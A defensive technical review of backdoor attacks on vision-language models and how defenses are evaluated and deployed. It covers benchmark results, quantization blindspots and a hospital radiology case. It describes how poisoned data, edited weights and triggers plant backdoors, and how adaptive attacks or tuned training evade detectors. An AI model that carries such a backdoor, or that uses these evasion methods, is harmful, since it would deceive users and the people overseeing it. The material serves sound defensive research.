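Most published tests of VLM scanners are too small to show whether a scanner would suit a large model library. If one checkpoint in 1,000 is backdoored, the false positive rate must be no more than about 0.1% for at least half the flags to be correct. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. EntropyScan flagged none of its 96 benign models, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms in a library of 10,000 models.

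### BackdoorVLM: many attacks, no defenses

A shared benchmark would solve part of the problem by standardizing the models, attacks and measures. BackdoorVLM does this for attacks on generative VLMs. It combines its five kinds of target with 12 attack methods and tests them on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about seven billion parameters. It contains no defense results, and its developers list poison detection and backdoor removal among the areas it does not yet support well. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers both attacks and defenses, but for text-only language models.

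BackdoorVLM is still useful for judging defense papers because it shows how much an attack's strength depends on the setting. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a simple trigger that combined text and an image element made both LLaVA and Qwen refuse 100% of the time. When the goal was to make the models call a car a banana, the same kind of trigger worked 77.5% of the time on LLaVA and 38.8% on Qwen. The ShadowCast attack, designed to swap similar concepts, never produced this swap on Qwen. In the EntropyScan tests, which used more poisoned data and a different setup, ShadowCast reached a 94.5% success rate. Defenses tested against ShadowCast in different papers may therefore have faced very different threats.

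Training details can also change what activates a backdoor. In one attack on LLaVA, the text half of a dual trigger alone produced a refusal every time. After the developers added training examples that paired only half the trigger with normal answers, the text half alone worked 9.3% of the time, while the full trigger still worked 98.8% of the time. A text-only detector might catch the first version and miss the second, even though both have the same name.

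### The review of defense evaluations

The broadest evidence on how researchers test defenses comes from work on image classifiers. Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025, then ran 15 defenses in more than 3,000 experiments, none on VLMs.

More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain tiny images in ten classes. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. Papers at AI conferences reported an attack success rate for about 65% of the defenses and clean accuracy for only 48%. Papers at security conferences reported attack success rate for about 80% and clean accuracy for about 39%. About 5% of the papers gave a running time.

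The experiments showed why omitting clean accuracy matters. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a defense called AIBD reduced average ASR to zero at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but the defended models classified only 3.5% of clean images correctly. Accuracy was about as low when the training data contained no poison.

Results on small datasets often did not hold on ImageNet. NAD, a repair method, was among the best on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Meta-Sift, a screening method, was the only defense tested that kept the attack success rate (ASR) at or below about 1% on ImageNet while preserving high accuracy.

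Results can also vary by chance between runs of the same experiment. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defense. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated widely for more than half of the defenses. A difference of a few points in ASR between single runs of two defenses is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Their test of model detectors used ten poisoned models. A detector that catches nine of the ten could have a true detection rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. The description mentions no clean models, so the test gives no false positive rate.

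Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, which they consider the fairest choice, though they acknowledge that this probably underestimated several methods. Their results therefore show how defenses perform without tuning more than how well they could perform. None of the percentages apply directly to VLMs. The VLM literature also relies on small models, with many results coming from LLaVA-1.5 or the one-billion-parameter version of Otter. CleanSight is an exception, with tests on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

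### Why five detectors found nothing at 8 bits

Developers often quantize a model before deployment, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whether backdoor defenses still work on quantized models. They trained two ResNet-18 classifiers, one on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs, and gave each a backdoor triggered by a small white square. They ran five defenses on each model at three levels of precision. With 8-bit weights, no defense detected either backdoor, although the triggers still worked more than 99% of the time.

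The drop in the overall detection rate from 20% to zero reflects only one defense, Neural Cleanse. At full precision, it flagged both models, while the other four defenses flagged neither.

The four failures may be due more to the test than to the defenses. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures normally look for poisoned examples in a training set, STRIP looks for triggered inputs, and Fine-Pruning repairs a model. Pandey and Ye converted all four into detectors that judge whether a model is backdoored. Their published procedure gives each defense the model and a clean dataset. If they followed it exactly, the first three had no poisoned examples or triggered inputs to find.

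On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the smallest pattern Neural Cleanse found for the target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 across all classes. On the 8-bit model, every class had the same size, 27.9, so no class stood out.

Pandey and Ye attribute this to rounding distorting the loss surface. A simpler explanation is that the search received no usable gradient. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) points out that current tools do not directly support calculating gradients for quantized models. The 4-bit results fit this explanation. For these, Pandey and Ye rounded the weights more coarsely but kept the calculations in ordinary floating-point numbers, and Neural Cleanse again detected the backdoor in the traffic-sign model. It missed the one in the CIFAR-10 model, whose clean accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%.

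If missing gradients are the cause, a defender can avoid the problem by scanning the full-precision model before quantizing it, as Pandey and Ye recommend. The same precaution makes sense for DECREE, CLIP-Inspector and AMDET, which also need gradients, although Pandey and Ye's study did not include VLMs. This scan is not enough on its own, because some backdoors become active only after compression. Quantization is also not a reliable repair, since Dabholkar and colleagues found that on VLMs it generally left the backdoor working or ruined the model's normal answers.

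### Attacks and thresholds known in advance

Researchers usually develop a defense with particular published attacks in mind, and some of those attacks are easy to stop. *Phantasia* adapts two older defenses to generative VLMs. One alters an image five times and measures how much the perplexity of the model's answers varies (perplexity is how unexpected a text is to a language model). The variation was small for triggered images, which distinguished nearly all of them from clean ones in tests with two attacks. The other deletes words that make an answer read unnaturally. It reduced the attack success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% for TrojVLM and from 93.2% to 2.9% for VLOOD.

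CleanSight's tests include TrojVLM and VLOOD, and PSR's include VLOOD. A near-zero ASR against these attacks is less impressive because a simple text filter does almost as well. That filter would do little to stop an attack whose false answers are fluent and depend on the image.

The way an attacker trains the model can matter as much as the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* tested three detectors on text-only classifiers, and they caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models in a standard benchmark. The researchers then varied how intensively the models were trained on the poisoned data. In 12 of 18 comparisons, backdoors were harder to detect when training was more or less intensive than usual. In one case, a detector's accuracy fell from 100% to zero. The attackers did not need a new kind of trigger or a special training objective.

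A VLM test that uses only the original trigger can also miss a working backdoor. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Skin* that an image can activate a backdoor planted through text.

Thresholds cause a similar problem. CASCADE's 5.79% false positive rate is for a threshold that catches every poisoned pair, which a developer can find only by knowing which pairs are poisoned. Chen and colleagues also report that CASCADE caught more than 98% of poisoned pairs at false positive rates between 0.3% and 0.6%. If it missed 2% of the 5,000 poisoned pairs in the example, 100 would remain.

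Some of CASCADE's settings were chosen by comparing detection results, which requires labeled poison. The number of bell curves in its mixture model matters a lot. AUROC was between 0.6 and 0.8 with one curve and highest with three. The size of the reference set matters much less, since CASCADE found all the poisoned pairs with anywhere from 50 to 400 references. A result that holds over a wide range of settings is more likely to carry over to a new dataset than one that depends on a single value.

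### When authors attack their own defense

An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defense, is a much better test than a list of older attacks. Abad and colleagues found that adaptive attackers were considered at all for only about 58% of the defenses they reviewed. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences.

VLM researchers now often test defenses against adaptive attacks, but usually only their own defenses. CASCADE, CleanSight and GARD all report that their defenses mostly withstood these attacks, as does BYORn, which replaces suspicious answers in a VLM's training data with answers the model generates itself.

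Results from developers' attacks on their own defenses are hard to interpret because a failed attack can mean either a strong defense or a weak attack. Developers know their method well, which helps them design a relevant attack, but they have little reason to keep improving the attack once it fails. They also tend to target the signal they believe makes the defense work, so the test may miss a weakness if the defense works for another reason.

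A defense's developers also decide what counts as success. When a weakened attack evaded DECREE, Feng and colleagues counted the result in DECREE's favor. Adaptive tests are easier to judge when they report detection and ASR for the same models and show how detection changes as the attacker gives up some ASR.

Tests by groups other than a defense's developers can reveal more, as when the GARD team built a BadCLIP variant that mostly survived InverTune's repair. But a rival team benefits when an older method does badly, and may spend less effort tuning it. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the variant's survival, because the repair worked once the GARD team gave InverTune the correct target. Only GARD's developers have run adaptive tests on GARD.

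## Which defenses fit which deployments

Published scores rarely settle which defense to use, but most defenders have few to choose from, because what they hold rules out the rest.

| Situation | What the defender holds | Available defenses | First step | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web data | The dataset, the training run and the finished weights | All five groups | Data screening | Poisoned pairs with true captions, and the few hundred pairs a filter may miss |
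| Fine-tuning a trusted model on outside data | The dataset, the tuning run and the original weights | All five groups | Data screening, after saving a copy of the original | A backdoor that was already in the trusted model |
| Offering fine-tuning on customers' data | The same, but often no trusted examples from the customer's field | All five groups, until the customer takes the weights away | Data screening | A customer who changes the poison until it passes |
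| Adopting a third-party checkpoint | The weights | Model detection, repair, and checks on inputs | A check of the model's origin, then model detection | A supplier who has tested the backdoor against known scanners |
| Using a model through an API | Inputs and replies | A few checks on inputs and answers | Evidence from the provider | Any backdoor whose output looks plausible |

### Defenders who control the training

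Scale is the main constraint in pretraining. Density screening would require a second pretraining run, and the robust training methods for dual encoders have not been tested on more than about three million pairs. CASCADE needs no preliminary run, so it is the natural first filter. Counting captions that recur hundreds of times would also find accidental triggers like the birthday-cake one. DECREE can then scan the finished image encoder for a backdoor that got past the filter.

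Official advice covers how the data arrives as well as what it contains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance with agencies from seven other countries and updated it in March 2026. The guidance advises organizations to keep outside data on isolated systems and test it for poisoning before moving it to internal ones. It also recommends checksums and digital signatures, but notes that these show only that the data matches what the source published. They won't detect changes an attacker made to a web page before it was collected. Digital Watch's *AI data risks prompt new global cybersecurity guidance* describes similar advice from a group of agencies that includes the US National Security Agency. That advice also includes regular audits of the system's behavior.

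A team that fine-tunes a trusted model is in the best position of the five because it has both the suspect data and the clean original model that PSR, OrthoPurify and EntropyScan require. It can screen the data with EVO-Detect, fine-tune, and then run OrthoPurify on the result as a precaution. None of this helps if the original model has a backdoor in its frozen image encoder, so the team should scan the encoder before it starts.

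A company that fine-tunes models for customers has the same access but less trustworthy data. Rong and colleagues give the example of a medical startup that uploads radiology images and reports to adapt a general model. The company probably has no radiology data, and it can't rely on "clean" examples from the startup, which may be the attacker or may have unknowingly collected poisoned data. BYE and TCAP need no clean examples, but they were much less effective than EVO-Detect, which used 64 clean examples and a control set. That improvement seems worth paying a radiologist to prepare 64 examples.

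The choice of defense also depends on what the company delivers. If it hosts the finished model, it can check every query with full access to the model's internals. If it hands over the weights, it can no longer run those checks, so any screening or repair has to happen first. A malicious customer can test the returned model with the trigger, see that the poison failed, and upload a modified version. Limiting repeated uploads and having a person review accounts with many flagged examples would slow this down.

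### Defenders who receive a finished model

The Microsoft report *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution in coding agents, which run commands on a computer. A VLM that only writes captions can't do that kind of damage, but its developers also depend on outside data and downloaded weights.

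The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) lists attackers other than the publisher who could alter a checkpoint before deployment, including an insider and someone with a stolen account or access to the build pipeline. They could also alter a model that an organization trained itself, so even internal models need an integrity check before use.

Anyone who downloads a checkpoint should first check that the file is safe to open. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes malware scanning as the first defense against malicious code in a model file, and a backdoor trained into the weights as a separate, subtler problem. The Australian guidance recommends using file formats that can't contain executable code and keeping a registry of the exact model versions an organization has tested and approved.

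The next check is whether the file is the one its developer released. A matching hash or signature rules out tampering after release. But *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, points out that hashes, signatures and lineage records do not establish that a model behaves safely. A valid signature proves only that the model came from a particular supplier, who may be dishonest.

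If the checkpoint is an adapted version of a known base model, the user can compare the two sets of weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft advises doing this before deployment and after every update. The comparison can expose a backdoor written into a few neurons because it makes large changes to a small number of weight vectors, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. It is less likely to expose a backdoor introduced through training, which showed only in the direction of the weight update in the OrthoPurify experiments.

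Without the base model, the evidence is weaker. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues tested scanners built by AI agents on language models with a few edited neurons. With no reference model, the scanners flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and 9.7% of the clean ones. If one candidate in 100 were edited, a flagged checkpoint would have about a 9% chance of being edited, and one that passed would have about a 0.1% chance. Such a scan is useful for choosing among several similar models, but it does not prove that any of them is clean.

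The Australian guidance suggests a better option, in which developers release a model's components with instructions for building it. For a fine-tuned VLM, these would be the base model, the tuning data and the training script. A user could then screen the data and repeat the fine-tuning, which would put them in the same, much stronger position as the team with a trusted original.

API customers depend on the provider for most of their protection. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) sets out a process in which health care organizations first decide whether the use of AI is justified, then evaluate the vendor and negotiate the contract. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), the guide's topics include how to track where data came from, whether outsiders can audit the model, and which third-party components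 it contains. For a VLM, the customer should ask which image encoder it uses, who fine-tuned it and on what data, and which backdoor scans the provider ran.

An independent auditor could check the answers. *CLIP-Inspector* describes a security firm that gets full access to a delivered model, examines it and makes a light repair if needed. The customer owns the weights in that scenario, but an API provider could give an auditor the same access under a confidentiality agreement.

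### A hospital with a downloaded radiology model

Suppose a hospital has downloaded a generative VLM that drafts radiology reports. It has the full weights and 500 trusted scans, each with a report by one of its own radiologists. It doesn't have the training data and can't find an official copy of the original model.

Without the training data, the hospital can't use screening or robust training. Repair is possible in principle but unlikely to work. PSR and OrthoPurify need the original weights, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data often fails, and GARD is for dual encoders and needs far more images. The hospital can look for a backdoor but probably can't remove one, so it has to decide whether to accept the model or find another.

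DECREE, which scans the image encoder, and HalluProbe, which scans the whole model, can both run without the original. Both need some care with medical images. Chest X-rays look much alike, so even a clean encoder may give them similar embeddings, and a small pattern might then cause a false alarm in DECREE. If the encoder came from a general-purpose model, ordinary photographs are a safer choice.

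HalluProbe has a similar problem. It flags a model when one word dominates the model's hallucinations, but a clean radiology model has a narrow vocabulary in which "lung" may come up constantly. The published threshold comes from general-purpose models, so the hospital could run the same scan on a few other radiology models to see what is usual. It should also check which word dominates. If "lung" dominates in every model, there is little reason to worry, but it would be suspicious if "normal" dominated in only one, because an attacker might want the model to overlook disease.

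The hospital should reject the model if either scan gives a result it can't explain. If the false positive rates from the published tests (about 2% for DECREE and 7% for HalluProbe) applied here and the errors were independent, a clean model would fail at least one scan about 9% of the time. That rate is acceptable if other models are available.

If the model passes, the hospital can also run CleanSight on each scan. Calibration uses 200 of the trusted scans, leaving 300 for measuring report quality. When CleanSight flags a scan, withholding the draft and sending the scan to a radiologist would be safer than blocking the suspicious parts, which might contain the disease. CleanSight had a false positive rate of about 4% in one test. At that rate, a hospital with 200 scans a day would get about eight false alarms a day, which its radiologists could probably handle.

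The hospital can prevent anyone from typing a trigger into the question simply by having its software always send the same instruction to the model. Image triggers are harder to exclude. An outsider would normally need access to the scanners or the image archive to insert one, but scans also arrive from other clinics. An attacker could even choose a trigger that already appears in ordinary scans, such as a marker that one brand of scanner prints on its images.

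If the developer's own release of the same radiology model is available, the hospital should download it, verify its checksum and discard the suspect copy. Scanning the new copy for backdoors is still worthwhile, because the developer could have planted one.

If the hospital means the general-purpose model that somebody adapted to radiology, it can also use EntropyScan, PSR and OrthoPurify. An EntropyScan alarm could reflect long training on X-rays rather than a backdoor. OrthoPurify is more useful because the hospital can apply it without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor. OrthoPurify would use 64 scans with their reports and CleanSight would use 200, leaving 236 for testing. Replacing OrthoPurify with PSR, which used 256 examples, would leave only 44. The hospital must calibrate CleanSight after the repair because the repair changes the model's attention.

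OrthoPurify might remove some of the model's medical knowledge along with the backdoor, because 64 scans can't represent everything the model learned. The 236 test scans would show a large loss, but at 85% accuracy the margin of error is about five percentage points in either direction. Diseases that appear in only one or two of the test scans would be effectively untested.

If the developer withdrew the download and offered the model only as a hosted service, the hospital would lose DECREE, CleanSight and every repair. It would probably lose HalluProbe too, unless the service returned next-token scores. It could still run the phrase test from Trap on Text, but that test would probably flag many clean scans, because radiology reports are full of stock phrases such as "no acute findings".

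A better check would be to run a second, unrelated model and have a radiologist read every scan on which the two disagree. The 500 trusted scans would still help show when the provider has changed the model. The Australian guidance recommends such tests at the start and periodically afterwards, and warns that the comparison is invalid if the reference data is also poisoned. Even with clean reference data, these tests would not reveal a backdoor, because none of the scans should contain the trigger.

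### The case for black-box detection

Rong and colleagues argue that retraining or modifying a model is too expensive for many deployments, and that detection at inference time is cheaper and more flexible. They present Trap on Text as especially suited to black-box settings with limited resources.

This is a good argument for a customer who can't get the weights, provided the service returns everything the detector uses and somebody can deal with the flagged inputs. The detector must also suit the likely attack. For example, Trap on Text would be a poor choice against an attack whose trigger is in the question or whose target varies with the question.

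Whether it takes less compute to check each query or screen the training data depends on how often people use the model. Trap on Text generates a second answer for every query. LLaVA took 9.9 seconds per answer in the BackdoorIDS test, so second answers to about 4,000 queries would take 11 hours, as long as EVO-Detect takes to screen 10,000 training examples. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs and screening also requires another fine-tuning run, but a busy service would quickly pass the break-even point. A model that answers a few dozen questions a day would take months to reach it.

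A company that fine-tunes models has the training data and the weights, so it has no reason to limit itself to black-box methods. It can look for a backdoor before anyone uses the model. A detector that checks live inputs receives the real trigger for the first time during an attack, and if it misses that input, the attack succeeds.

Independence is a better reason to use an outside check, even for a defender with full access to the model. PRISM is independent of the suspect model because it uses a separate VLM. Trap on Text is presented as a black-box method but lacks this independence, because it compares two answers from the suspect model.

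### The case for screening early

Screening has advantages for anyone who controls the training data. They only have to do it once, it adds no computation to later queries, and it benefits everyone who builds on the model. According to the Australian guidance, preventative measures are often more effective than detection "for data risks".

Screening training data prevents only backdoors that would come from that data. Even a perfect screen will miss a backdoor that an attacker adds by editing the finished weights, as Dabholkar and colleagues did with VLMs and Zeng and colleagues did with language models. It will also miss a backdoor in a downloaded image encoder, because the examples that planted it were in someone else's dataset.

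The screen must also remove enough of the poisoned pairs, since a few hundred left in the training data can still create a backdoor. The final model therefore needs its own test, even if the screening seemed to work.

Some screening methods, including BYE, TCAP and EVO-Detect, first fine-tune a model on the suspect data. That model may contain the backdoor the company wants to prevent. The company has to make sure that nobody deploys it by mistake, for example because a deadline is close and the model's ordinary test scores look fine.

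Anyone who has the training data should screen it first. Even if the data is clean, the finished weights need protection against later changes, which depends more on access controls and signed files than on backdoor research.

### When layers fail together

NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance*, a notice about the same international advice, encourages organizations to combine measures as "defence-in-depth". How much a second layer adds depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. If two layers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that passes both is

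$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two defense layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%, and if the correlation is 1, the second layer adds nothing.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes attacks are chosen at random. An attacker who knows both layers will look for one backdoor that passes both. Defenders should therefore ask whether such a backdoor exists, which they can't learn from average miss rates.

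BYE screens uploads and Trap on Text checks queries, so a company using both has defenses that act at different stages and measure different things. A trigger phrase in the user's question could still pass both, because BYE looks for attention concentrated on part of an image and Trap on Text replaces the question. Adding CleanSight would help somewhat, but CleanSight and BYE both depend on unusual attention.

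Some layers of defense depend on the same trusted material. EntropyScan, PSR, OrthoPurify and a direct comparison of weights all assume that the base model is clean, so a hospital that used all four would be no better protected against a backdoor in that model. EVO-Detect and OrthoPurify each need 64 clean examples, and a team might use the same ones for both. If some of those examples were poisoned, both methods could become less effective. The team could reduce that risk with little extra effort by using separate examples from different sources.

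The Australian guidance recommends training several models on different data and investigating when their results differ. But models that share a trigger, as two CLIP models apparently shared the birthday-cake trigger, would give the same wrong answer. An ensemble therefore protects best when its models were trained on data from different sources.

One defense can also change how well another works. CleanCLIP fine-tuning did not stop BadCLIP, but it made the triggered images easier for BDetCLIP to find. A repair could also make model detection harder. EntropyScan did worse on weak backdoors, so a model whose backdoor was only weakened might pass a later scan. It makes sense to scan both before and after the repair.

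Limits on what a model can do are the least likely to share these weaknesses, because they don't require anyone to recognize a backdoor. Microsoft's recommendations for agents, as listed by Pogorelec, include minimal permissions, isolated environments for running code, and human approval for actions with serious consequences. A VLM that operates a browser or a robot needs similar limits.

The hospital's equivalent is a rule that no report enters a patient's record until a radiologist has signed it. This layer can also lose its independence, because a radiologist who reads the model's draft first may be less likely to notice what it left out. The hospital should therefore have radiologists record their own findings before they see the draft.
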